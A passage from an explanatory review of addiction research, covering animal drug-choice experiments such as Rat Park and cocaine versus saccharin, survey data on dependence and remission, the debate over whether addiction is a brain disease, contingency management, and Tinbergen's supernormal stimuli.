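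All these models have difficulty accounting for the setting in which a drug is taken. Badiani and colleagues found that none of the existing models they examined fully explained its opposite effects on heroin and cocaine. To do so, a model would need a component through which the same surroundings could make one drug more rewarding and the other less so. In *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, Manu (2025) also calls for models that take more account of psychology and the circumstances in which people use drugs.

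## Experiments that give animals a choice between a drug and something else

In most laboratory studies of addiction, the animal can take a drug but has nothing else to do. Researchers run a tube into a vein in a rat's neck, connect it to a pump and put the rat in a small box for a few hours a day. Each press of a lever delivers a dose. If the rat learns to press, the drug is reinforcing. But the rat gives up very little by pressing, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment what it would give up for the drug.

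How often an animal presses for a drug is a poor guide to how much it values the drug, just as it is with brain stimulation. Above a certain dose, animals take a drug less often as the dose rises. But *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012) reports that monkeys choosing between a small and a large dose of cocaine almost always choose the large one. In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two rewards and count how often it takes each, as Rossi and Stutz did with brain stimulation and food. Banks and Negus checked the 50 most recent animal studies of intravenous drug-taking and found that only three had used a choice test.

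### Rat Park

In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada built a rat colony that became known as Rat Park. It had a floor area of 8.8 square metres, nearly 200 times that of a standard laboratory cage, and contained cedar shavings, nesting boxes and rats of both sexes. The researchers compared how much morphine these rats drank with how much rats in separate cages drank. In the popular version of the story, the rats in Rat Park refused the drug.

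*Rat Park*, by Gage and Sumnall, recounts that the first study, from 1978, began with 22 rats in a colony and 10 in cages. When morphine solution was the only drink, the colony rats drank more of it. When the rats could later choose water instead, the caged rats drank more morphine than the colony rats. The caged females drank the most, but only two of them were still alive. A study the following year, with 36 rats that had never had morphine, found a clear difference between colony and caged rats only when the solution was very sweet.

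Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues moved half their rats from cage to colony, or from colony to cage, at 65 days old (*Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine*, 1981). They then offered the rats water and sweetened morphine. The table gives average intake for the males at one concentration, with four rats in each group.

| Housing before day 65 | Housing during the test | Morphine per day (mg per kg of body weight) |
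|---|---|---|
| Cage | Cage | 41 |
| Colony | Cage | 58 |
| Cage | Colony | 15 |
| Colony | Colony | 2 |

Where the rats lived during the test affected their morphine intake much more than where they had grown up. At a higher concentration, the caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as the colony males, but this figure comes from only two days of data because an equipment fault destroyed the other three. Females showed the same pattern less clearly.

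Alexander and colleagues suggested that colony rats avoid morphine because it interferes with mating, fighting and building nests. By this account, a caged rat has less reason to avoid morphine because it can do none of these things. They doubted that the caged rats were drinking morphine to relieve the stress of isolation, because isolated rats that are not already dependent usually refuse opiates unless the solution is sweet.

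A weak point is that the researchers measured drinking differently in the two groups. They weighed the caged rats' bottles, but in the colony they counted drops with a light beam and identified each drinker on video. Gage and Sumnall point out that underestimating leakage from the bottles would have created a false difference. But leakage alone probably doesn't explain the result, because colony males drank as much of the morphine-free sweet solutions as caged males did. Pregnancy could also have affected what the colony females drank, and dominant rats may have kept others away from the morphine.

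Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption* (Petrie, 1996) describes two experiments, each with 20 caged and 20 colony rats. In one, a computer weighed what each colony rat drank, and the colony rats drank at least as much morphine as the caged rats. In the other, Petrie weighed the colony's shared containers. The caged rats drank more of the three weaker morphine solutions than the colony rats, but the gap was much smaller than in 1981, and Petrie could not test its significance without knowing how much each colony rat had drunk. The main change from 1981 was that the caged rats drank much less. The supplier had replaced its breeding colony in November 1979, after Alexander's experiment, so Petrie's rats may have differed genetically from Alexander's.

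*Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989) compared rats housed alone with rats housed in groups of ten. In the first week, 63% of the isolated rats and 35% of the grouped rats took more heroin than the occasional presses rats make for salt water could explain. By the fifth week, the figures were 91% and 82%. Housing made no significant difference to cocaine use.

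So rats housed with others still learn to take heroin. But the experiment did not fully test Alexander's idea, because every rat was alone in a bare chamber whenever it could take the drug. Bozarth and colleagues could not test rats in groups because the animals would tangle and gnaw the tubes. To find out whether another activity can compete with a drug, researchers have to offer both at once.

### Cocaine or sweet water

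In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), Serge Ahmed's group in Bordeaux gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, receiving only the reward they chose. Although the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty and saccharin has no calories, 94% of them preferred it to cocaine. When the alternative was plain water, they preferred cocaine.

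The researchers then tried to make cocaine more attractive. They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They gave other rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake more than tripled. They also let some rats take cocaine for an hour just before choosing. In every case, the rats still preferred saccharin on average.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) pooled five years of such experiments. Only 16 of 184 rats (9%) preferred cocaine, and the share stayed below 15% even among the rats that had taken the most. The share rose slightly with past use. This rise was not statistically significant, but 16 cocaine-preferring rats spread over five levels of use are too few to rule out a modest effect.

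Cantin and colleagues also showed why willingness to work can be a misleading measure of a drug's value. When they offered one reward at a time and kept raising the number of lever presses required, rats would press about twice as many times for a dose of cocaine as for a drink of sweet water. Yet most of the same rats chose sweet water when they could have either. Cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose made the rats more active and helped them press for the next. When other rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, they worked about equally hard for both but still chose the sweet water.

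When sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine, rats chose the two equally often. When it took sixteen times as many, 10 of 11 rats that had preferred sweet water switched to cocaine.

### Whether sweetness wins because it comes sooner

A rat tastes saccharin less than two seconds after pressing the lever, while Lenoir and colleagues estimated that cocaine takes about six seconds to act. That gap could affect which one rats choose, because animals strongly prefer immediate rewards. Banks and Negus describe monkeys that chose a large dose of cocaine over a small one when both arrived immediately, but chose the small one more often as the researchers delayed the large one for longer.

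Lenoir and colleagues tested this objection by delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it, so a head start of a few seconds cannot be the whole explanation. But cocaine's effects on brain chemistry peak between 4 and 20 seconds after an injection begins, so even the longest delay may not have removed the head start completely. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (Nowak, Estes and colleagues, 2025) cites other experiments in which delaying the non-drug reward did shift rats' choices towards the drug, so the 94% figure applies to sweet water that arrives almost at once.

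### Company as the alternative

Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues gave rats a choice between a drug and the company of another rat. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that they first housed rats in pairs and trained one of each pair to press a lever for access to a partner. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a 2021 experiment in which rats always chose company over cocaine unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment. Venniro's group had earlier found that company also prevented rats from taking methamphetamine.

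Alcohol gave the opposite result. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 of 32 male rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. The researchers then tried unfamiliar partners and kept some rats alone for weeks. Isolation made rats press more for company, but when given a choice, both isolated and group-housed rats took alcohol about 96% of the time. They kept choosing it until it required at least ten times as many presses as company.

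A general preference for alcohol does not explain this result. The same laboratory had given more than 600 rats a choice between alcohol and saccharin, and only about 15% chose alcohol. Company may have been a weak reward in Augier's experiments, because each visit lasted less than a minute and many of the rats lived with others anyway. But if so, isolating rats should have made them choose company more often, and it did not.

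Company can encourage drug use instead of competing with it. In *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats*, the same response brought both cocaine and contact with another rat, and the contact encouraged cocaine use. People often take drugs with friends, so more company does not necessarily reduce drug use.

### When animals choose cocaine over food

In the drug experiment closest to the story of the starving rat, Aigner and Balster (1978) let rhesus monkeys choose between cocaine injections and food, with no other source of food. Banks and Negus report that over eight days the monkeys almost always chose cocaine and lost 6 to 10% of their body weight. The experiment was too short to show whether they would have starved, but they were plainly giving up food they needed.

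Later experiments show that this preference depends on the terms of the choice. Monkeys choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger amount of food, and more often when they have already eaten. Cantin and colleagues note that in several recent monkey experiments, food required 100 presses and cocaine only 10. With requirements like those, most of their rats would have chosen cocaine too.

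Withdrawal makes animals choose some drugs more often, but perhaps not others. Banks and Negus report that opioid-dependent monkeys in withdrawal choose opioids over food much more often, and that methadone prevents the increase. When they gave monkeys extra access to cocaine, daily intake rose more than tenfold, but neither the extra cocaine nor its removal significantly changed how often the monkeys chose cocaine over food. Koob's account of addiction therefore fits the opioid results better than the cocaine results.

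Nowak and colleagues made sucrose harder for rats to get over the course of a single session. Cocaine always took three lever presses, while the number needed for a sucrose pellet rose from one on the first trial to 50 on the twenty-first. The rats mostly chose sucrose early in the session and cocaine later. No comparison group chose between sucrose and salt water, so some of the switching may have been frustration with the extra presses. But rats chose the cocaine lever less often when it stopped delivering cocaine, so they were pressing it at least partly for the drug.

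### Cocaine that comes with a shock

Researchers can also punish animals for taking the drug, as Lüscher's group did with shocks in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*. Of the 35 mice, 27 cut back on cocaine and 8 kept taking it, even though a light signalled when a shock was coming.

The mice's earlier cocaine use did not predict which group they would end up in. Both groups had taken similar amounts and worked equally hard for a dose. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the mice that persisted had already collected more light.

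The researchers also examined connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to two types of cell in the dorsal striatum. In mice examined before any shocks, cocaine had strengthened the connections to only one type. After the shocks, the persistent mice had strong connections to both types, while in the others the original change had disappeared. The difference therefore seems to have developed during the sessions with shocks, but the researchers had to kill each mouse to measure its connections, so they could not track the change within one animal.

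Mice in one experiment could take cocaine and risk a shock, or go without a reward. According to *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?*, studies of compulsive cocaine use almost never offer an alternative. When Nowak and colleagues followed each cocaine choice with ten seconds of loud noise, rats chose cocaine less. The males took more sucrose instead, but the females did not. There were only seven rats of each sex, so this difference needs repeating. In an experiment that Banks and Negus describe, monkeys chose cocaine more often when the alternative, food, was paired with an unpleasant injection of histamine.

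### The animals that persist, and the limits of a cage

Some earlier studies also found that only a minority of rats became addicted, but Cantin and colleagues argue that the scoring guaranteed this result. A rat counted as showing a sign of addiction only if it scored in roughly the top third, so no more than about a third could qualify. A choice test has no such limit, because every rat could choose cocaine.

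The few rats that preferred cocaine drank about as much sweet water as the others when they had to sample it, so they were not avoiding it. But when they had to sample cocaine, they pressed for it after an average of 16 seconds, compared with 54 for the rest. Cantin and colleagues also kept three of them hungry and replaced the saccharin with sugar, which has calories. All three still preferred cocaine. For eight other hungry rats, the same change nearly doubled the work that the sweet water had to require before cocaine became equally attractive. Three rats are very few, but their behaviour looks more like addiction than that of a rat with only one lever to press.

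Animals that choose the drug may not be a fixed type, because the share that chooses it depends on the drug and on what else is available. About 9% of rats chose cocaine over saccharin and about 15% chose alcohol over saccharin, but nearly all of Augier's rats chose alcohol over company. None of these experiments tested whether the animals that choose cocaine over saccharin also persist through shocks.

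Some findings carry over to people. Cantin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people dependent on cocaine chose it over money more often than long-term users who were not dependent. Nowak and colleagues cite another in which people chose cocaine more often when the money took more work to earn. Programmes that pay people to stay off drugs apply the same principle.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. They can depend on details as small as whether the rat lives in the test chamber, which mattered in Badiani's experiments and, in *Heroin versus cocaine*, reversed rats' choice between the two drugs. The experimenter also decides which rewards are available, how much work they take and when they arrive. Gage and Sumnall point out that nobody controls people's access to drugs in this way, and that poverty and social exclusion can leave people without the alternatives. Lenoir's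 rats could have sweet water within two seconds of giving up a dose of cocaine, whereas a person who stops using it may wait months for a job or new friends.

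## How many drug users become addicted, how many stop, and whether addiction is a disease

Large surveys of the public estimate how often drug use leads to addiction outside the laboratory and how long the addiction lasts.

### The share of users who become addicted

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, analysed interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They used the term "dependence" from an earlier edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual. They classed people as dependent if they had shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal or failed attempts to cut down, for a month or repeatedly over a longer period. They counted anyone who had taken a drug even once without medical direction as a user of that drug.

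Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used a larger survey, the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC). Its definition of dependence required three of seven signs within a year. They also estimated how many users, including those who had only recently started, would become dependent over their lifetimes. Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects drug research, quotes their estimates for the first ten years of use.

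| Drug | Dependent by the time of the interview (Anthony and colleagues) | Dependent within ten years of first use (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Dependent at some point in life (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 16% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | – | – |
| Cocaine | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 11% | 23% |
| Other stimulants | 11% | – | – |
| Cannabis | 9% | 6% | 9% |
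| Painkillers | 8% | – | – |
| Psychedelics | 5% | – | – |

Most people who try a drug other than tobacco never become dependent on it. But this group includes people who tried a drug once and disliked it, so the risk for weekly users is higher. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) examined weekly users separately for this reason.

The estimates for nicotine differ so much partly because nicotine dependence develops slowly. It took about 27 years for half the cases to appear, compared with about four years for cocaine. NESARC also seems to have left out many people who had smoked only a few times. It had just over half as many nicotine users as drinkers, whereas Anthony and colleagues found more than four-fifths as many.

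The estimate for heroin is imprecise because only 1.5% of the sample had tried it, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 34%. Robinson and Berridge cite a range of 25 to 40% for people who try heroin, but say that under 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. They also note that nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, yet it has the highest rate in both surveys. How much pleasure a drug gives is therefore a poor guide to the risk of addiction, although nicotine's rate may also be high because tobacco is legal and easy to use all day.

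The newest national figures look worse. SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, estimates from more than 60,000 responses that 44.6 million people aged 12 or over, or 15.3% of that age group, had a substance use disorder in 2025. About 26 million of them had a disorder involving drugs other than alcohol. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) estimates that 69.8 million people used an illicit drug that year, so there were 37 people with a drug use disorder for every 100 users. Anthony and colleagues found 15 per 100 for drugs other than alcohol and tobacco.

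Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Two of eleven signs are now enough for a diagnosis, and the 2025 comparison leaves out everyone who tried a drug years ago and stopped. The count of disorders may also include people who took prescribed medicines as directed. Only 30.6 million adults thought they had ever had a problem with drugs or alcohol, while 44.6 million people met the definition in 2025 alone. Some people don't recognise that they have a serious problem, but the definition probably also covers many whose drug use does them little harm.

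### Heroin users who came home from Vietnam

In 1971, American officials feared that soldiers would bring heroin addiction home from Vietnam. The army had begun testing soldiers' urine before they left. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues then interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned that September, oversampling men who had tested positive. They also collected new urine samples so they would not have to rely only on the men's accounts.

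*Beyond America's War on Drugs* reports that 45% of the veterans had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. According to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, 5% of those who had been addicted there were still addicted in their first year home. In *Quitting Drugs*, Heyman (2013) reports that 95% were in remission after one year, 88% after three and 96% after 24, and that urine or hair tests supported the men's answers each time.

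Hardly any of this recovery came through treatment. Heyman reports that only 6% of the men who had been dependent when they left Vietnam went into treatment. Nearly 70% of them relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12% of those who went without it. The men who sought treatment were probably those finding it hardest to stop, so their higher relapse rate does not show that treatment harmed them.

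Some critics answered that the veterans had never been addicted. Heyman objects that if recovery proves a person was never addicted, no evidence could show that addicted people recover. A more serious limitation is that several things changed at once when the men came home. Heroin was more expensive and harder to find, the men were no longer at war, and they were away from the places and people they associated with the drug. We can't determine from the study which change mattered most. The men were also unlike most heroin users in the United States, because the draft had chosen many of them largely by lot. The study shows that ordinary young men can become addicted to heroin and recover, but not that someone who stays where they became addicted will recover as easily.

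### How many stop, and how many do so without treatment

Heyman calculated remission rates from four national surveys. If 10% of people have ever been dependent on a drug and 2% were dependent in the past year, the other 8% are in remission, a rate of 80%. For drugs other than alcohol and tobacco, three surveys from 1990 to 2003 gave rates of 76%, 83% and 81%. An earlier survey gave 57%, but people counted as in remission only if they had no symptoms. In the later surveys they could have up to two symptoms, so someone in remission may still have been using the drug.

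Heyman also used data from Lopez-Quintero's group to estimate how long dependence lasts. A simple equation fits the results closely:

share in remission after t years = A(1 − e⁻ʳᵗ)

A is the share who will eventually stop, and r determines how quickly they do. For cocaine, r is about 0.17, so each year roughly 16% of those who will eventually stop but haven't yet do so.

| Drug | Time until half are in remission | In remission after 10 years | In remission after 15 years |
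|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 79% | 89% |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 69% | 81% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 40% | 49% |
| Cigarettes | 30 years | 20% | 28% |

Dependence on illegal drugs typically begins at about 20, so most people who become dependent on cocaine or cannabis have stopped by about 30. Some may have switched to another drug, but Heyman notes that dependence on *any* illegal drug falls steeply with age, which would not happen if most people were only switching. The time to remission also differs greatly between groups. Among Americans who had been dependent on cocaine, half of white people were in remission after about three years, compared with eight years for half of Black people.

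Only 16% of the people in NESARC who were currently dependent on drugs were in treatment, even though the survey counted self-help groups and religious counselling as treatment. Since most dependent people eventually stop, Heyman infers that most do so without professional help. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who isn't in treatment this year may have had it earlier.

John Kelly and colleagues surveyed US adults for *Prevalence and pathways of recovery from drug and alcohol problems in the United States population* (2017). About 9% said they had once had a drug or alcohol problem but no longer did. Of these, 46% said they had resolved it without treatment, medication or a support group, so natural recovery is common.

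In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 73% of adults who thought they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem said they had recovered or were in recovery. This is close to Heyman's figures, but it is weaker evidence because respondents decided for themselves what counted as a problem and as recovery.

### Whether the surveys miss the worst cases

Household surveys leave out people in jail, and SAMHSA's also leaves out homeless people who are not in shelters. Both groups probably include many people with severe addictions. Heyman cites an estimate by Wilson Compton and colleagues that leaving out prisoners makes drug dependence look about a fifth less common than it is.

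Suppose a survey finds 100 people who have ever been dependent, 80 of whom have stopped. If it missed another 25, none of whom had stopped, the remission rate would be 80 out of 125, or 64%. The rate would fall to 20% only if the survey missed 300 such people for every 100 it found. Heyman considers this absurd, because it would mean that nearly 20 million more Americans were addicted without anyone noticing. But missing 60 for every 100 would lower the rate to 50%, and an error of that size is easier to imagine for a drug like heroin.

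Surveys also leave out people who have died, and those who keep using drugs are more likely to die. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, say that people addicted to opioids die at about 15 times the rate of the general population, and that fewer than 30% of survivors have achieved stable abstinence after 10 to 30 years. They also criticize the NESARC analysis behind Heyman's argument for leaving out opioids.

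*Probability and predictors of remission from life-time prescription drug use disorders* (Blanco, Secades-Villa and colleagues, 2013) partly fills this gap with another analysis of NESARC, covering 521 people who had abused or been dependent on prescription opioids. Half were in remission within about five years, and the researchers estimated that more than 96% would eventually reach remission. These people may have had much milder problems than heroin users in a clinic, and the survey began in 2001, before illegally made fentanyl was widespread.

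The old figures are a poor guide to the present because of fentanyl. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded more than 70,000 US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, in 2023. SAMHSA's survey estimated that only 627,000 people used illegally made fentanyl that year, but it probably missed many users, including some who did not know what they were taking. If both numbers were right, about one user in nine would have died within the year. SAMHSA's estimate of opioid use disorder also leaves out illegally made fentanyl.

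A higher death rate also means that fewer people live long enough to quit. If 15% of people with an addiction quit each year and 1% die of it, about 94% will eventually quit. If 10% die each year instead, only 60% will, even though the yearly chance of quitting is the same.

### Mild cases, faulty recall and patients in clinics

Some people who seem to have recovered may never have been addicted. Heilig and colleagues cite a study that interviewed people twice, five years apart, about whether they had ever met the definition of alcohol dependence. Anyone who qualified at the first interview should also have qualified at the second. Among those who qualified the first time, about 90% of women and 95% of men from treatment units did so again, compared with only about 30% of women and 65% of men in the general population.

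Heilig and colleagues conclude that the definition picks up many mild cases that are not reliable diagnoses. Including these cases would make remission look more common than it is. Forgetting can have the opposite effect, because the survey won't count someone as recovered if they were dependent at 20 but no longer remember it at 45. The study therefore shows that the remission rates are uncertain, but not how far off they are.

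People sometimes report more drug use than tests detect. When researchers contacted the Vietnam veterans again in 1996, 6% said they had used opiates in the past 90 days, but hair tests detected use in only 4.5%. Heyman says people tend to answer honestly unless the truth could get them into trouble.

Recovery looks much less likely in clinics. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* quotes a British report from 1926 that called relapse "the rule and permanent cure the exception". Doctors often see people who have tried and failed to stop on their own, and these patients are more likely to have other psychiatric disorders.

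Long follow-ups of patients are more encouraging. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that the share of an Australian group who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% at the start of the study to 24.4% after 18 to 20 years. This does not contradict Heilig and colleagues' figure, because a month without heroin is a much weaker standard than stable abstinence.

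The evidence suggests that most people who meet the usual survey definitions of addiction eventually stop meeting them. This is less clear for severe opioid addiction. A minority of people addicted to other drugs also do not recover. Heilig and colleagues calculate from NESARC that almost 10% of people with alcohol dependence, or more than 1% of the US population, never went into remission during the survey.

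### Is addiction a brain disease?

In 1997, Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared that addiction is a brain disease. He wanted to replace the view that addicted people are weak or immoral. Volkow, who later became director, and Koob developed the idea with their account of how drugs alter the circuits for reward, stress and self-control. Leshner and Volkow also described addiction as chronic and relapsing.

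Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, argues that the remission figures refute the view that addiction is a disease. Addicted people often say they quit because of money, fear of arrest or a wish to be better parents. These are ordinary reasons for making a decision, and they do not cure Alzheimer's disease or cancer. Early studies of the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, also found that patients under legal supervision were more likely to stay off drugs. Six months after leaving, 31% of patients on parole and 27% of those on probation were abstinent, compared with 13% of voluntary patients. However, the patients were not randomly assigned to these groups.

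Heyman explains addiction as an unwise choice that results from *melioration*, the tendency to choose whatever is best at the moment and ignore how it will affect later choices. Suppose a day without a drug is worth 10 units of well-being and a day with it is worth 12, but each day of use lowers the value of each of the next seven days by 1 unit. On any given day, taking the drug is worth 2 units more than not taking it. Yet someone who takes it every day ends up with 5 units a day, compared with 10 for someone who never takes it. In laboratory experiments with this structure, people often settle on the option that leaves them worse off overall.

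Heyman's boldest claim is that drugs' effects on the brain do not make quitting harder once a person is dependent. If they did, he reasons, people who had been dependent for longer would be less likely to quit in any given year. Instead, the yearly quitting rate seems to stay about the same. He also takes the smooth curves as evidence against dividing addicted people into those who can quit and those who cannot.

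But an average quitting rate can hide changes in individuals. Quitting could become harder with each year of drug use and easier as people settle into jobs and families, and the two effects could cancel out. The damage might also happen before someone becomes dependent, in which case the quitting rate would be low from the start. The curves also don't rule out two groups of people, those who eventually stop and those who never do. Heyman's own equations level off at 95% for alcohol and 98% for cocaine, which leaves 5% and 2% who never stop. The surveys had too few long-term cocaine users to show clearly whether the quitting rate falls in later years.

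Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, accepts that addiction changes the brain but denies that this makes it a disease. He argues that similar changes happen whenever people repeatedly pursue something they strongly want, and compares addiction to falling in love. In his view, addiction is a deep form of learning, and recovery involves more learning.

Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015), in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, want alternatives to calling addiction either a moral failure or a disease. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher, argues elsewhere that addicted people have some control over their drug use and can be responsible for it without deserving blame. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, write that people take drugs for reasons, such as to relieve distress, and that these reasons become obvious when people stop taking drugs and still struggle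 with work and relationships.

Heilig and colleagues concede that addiction need not be chronic, that many people recover without treatment, that doctors cannot identify addiction from a brain scan, and that neuroscientists paid too little attention to people's social circumstances. But they point out that doctors do not diagnose schizophrenia or migraine from a brain scan either. They define disease as a label for a group of harmful changes in how the body works, and consider the label useful if it helps doctors decide whom to treat.

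With "disease" defined this way, much of the dispute is about words. Heyman's comparison with Alzheimer's disease is a weak reply to someone who compares addiction to type 2 diabetes, in which a patient's choices also affect the outcome. Lewis's argument has a similar weakness, because normal learning can still do enough harm to need treatment. *Beyond the brain circuit* discusses whether the brain changes in addiction are an irreversible disease or a state that can change with a person's circumstances, but Heilig and colleagues do not think the disease is irreversible.

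The word "compulsion" causes the same confusion. Critics often take it to mean that addicted people cannot choose otherwise, and object that some do. Heilig and colleagues say the word was never meant that way. Heyman could accept almost all of their view, which is that addicted people can choose well most of the time but are more likely than others to make a harmful choice, even when better options are available.

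They do disagree about whether changes caused by drugs help cause these harmful choices. Heyman wrote in 2013 that no published study had shown that such changes cause compulsive use, or even a stronger preference for the drug. Heilig and colleagues rely on animal experiments for causal evidence, since scans of people who are already addicted cannot settle the question. Scanning people before they start using a drug and following them for years would be a better test, because it could also show whether the changes predict who will have trouble quitting.

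Whether the word "disease" helps patients is also a factual question. Heilig and colleagues warn that rejecting the word keeps people from getting treatment. SAMHSA estimates that only 15.7% of people with opioid use disorder received medication for it in 2025. Among people who felt they needed treatment for alcohol or drug use and did not get it, 82.5% thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own. Calling addiction a disease might persuade some of them to seek help, or it might convince others that they cannot change, and the survey cannot show which effect would be larger.

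### Offering people money instead of drugs

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, gave regular crack cocaine users a choice much like the one Ahmed's group gave rats. The participants, who lived in a hospital ward during the study, sampled a dose of cocaine in the morning and could then choose several times that day between another dose and $5 in cash or a voucher. As John Tierney reported in *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts* (The New York Times, 2013), they usually chose the drug when the dose was large, but often took the $5 when the dose was small. Hart later ran similar experiments with methamphetamine users. When he raised the offer to $20, every crack and methamphetamine user in the studies took the money, even though they would not receive it until the study ended weeks later.

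This is strong evidence against the idea that an addicted person who is offered a drug cannot refuse it. It is weaker evidence that they could keep refusing for months, because the participants were not trying to quit and had no dealers or drug-using friends in the ward. Refusing one dose is also much easier than giving up the drug for good.

Trials of *contingency management*, which pays people to stay off drugs, come closer to the real problem. Patients give urine samples several times a week and earn a reward for each one that shows no drug use. Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested this treatment in the early 1990s. Their first programme for cocaine users produced longer abstinence than a twelve-step programme, but Higgins's programme also included education about drugs, so the rewards may not have been the only cause.

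Their 1994 trial, *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, dealt with this by giving all 40 patients the same counselling. Half could also earn vouchers to exchange for goods. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% in the other group. The longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other.

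Later trials confirmed that rewards work while patients are receiving them. Benishek and colleagues (2014), in *Prize-based contingency management for the treatment of substance abusers*, pooled trials in which each clean sample earned a chance to win a prize. At the end of treatment, the average patient in the prize groups did 0.46 standard deviations better than the average patient in the comparison groups, a moderate effect. The advantage shrank to 0.33 three months after treatment and was gone by six months.

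*Long-term efficacy of contingency management treatment* (Ginley and colleagues, 2021) found a small lasting benefit across 23 trials that used drug tests. About half a year after the rewards stopped, the odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for patients who had received them as for comparison patients. If 30% of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 34% of the rewarded patients would be.

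Heyman's theory explains both results well. A reward for a clean sample makes abstinence the better choice that day, and when the rewards stop, the drug becomes the better choice again unless something else in the person's life has changed. But supporters of the disease model can also explain both results, because a disease can return when treatment stops, as hypertension does when patients stop taking their tablets.

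## Exaggerated stimuli: processed food, gambling machines and social media

Drugs and electrodes act directly on the brain's reward system. Doughnuts, slot machines and phone notifications reach it only through the senses and the gut, as ordinary experiences do, so their makers can engineer only the stimulus. If people still lose control over their use of these products, then reward can be hijacked without direct access to the brain.

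### How a reward loses its link to fitness

Animals evolved to find certain things rewarding that used to go along with survival and reproduction, because descendants themselves arrive too late to guide what an animal does today. Sweetness, for example, was a sign of ripe fruit and therefore of energy. This proxy works only while most sweet things are nourishing. Saccharin is sweet without providing calories, and most of Ahmed's rats preferred it to cocaine. Biologists call it *evolutionary mismatch* when a trait that suited an animal's old environment does harm in a new one.

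A proxy can also fail in extreme cases where it was never tested. Suppose a bird prefers the larger of two eggs because small eggs seldom hatch. The preference works well for every egg a bird can lay. No bird lost its chicks by choosing a melon-sized egg, so selection never set an upper limit on the preference. If an experimenter makes an egg that size and the bird prefers it to its own, the artificial egg is a supernormal stimulus.

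### Fake eggs, painted beaks and beer bottles

Tinbergen's birds chose giant plaster eggs over their own. His pupil Gerard Baerends later took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling and watched which ones the gulls rolled back into their nests. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about colour or spots. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but tried very hard to retrieve big ones with rounded corners. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* repeats a more dramatic version, in which birds preferred to sit on a giant cube. Baerends's results suggest that an exaggerated stimulus still has to keep some features of the real thing.

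In his best-known experiment, Tinbergen showed herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak, cardboard heads with patches of various colours. In the original data from 1948, the chicks pecked more at black than at red, though people often cite the result as a preference for red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited* that Tinbergen had shown the red-patched head more often than any other. He later blamed this for the result and adjusted his figures. Machteld (2013), a former student of Carel ten Cate's, recounts that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate compared them with Tinbergen's publications and found that his accounts departed further from the data over the years.

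Ten Cate's group then ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the models. The red patch ranked first when they showed every model equally often, but not when they showed the patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had. Tinbergen had described the version with equal showings but never ran it, and he guessed its result correctly. The chicks also lost interest in the red patch disproportionately when they saw it too often, unlike the rats that pressed for brain stimulation hour after hour.

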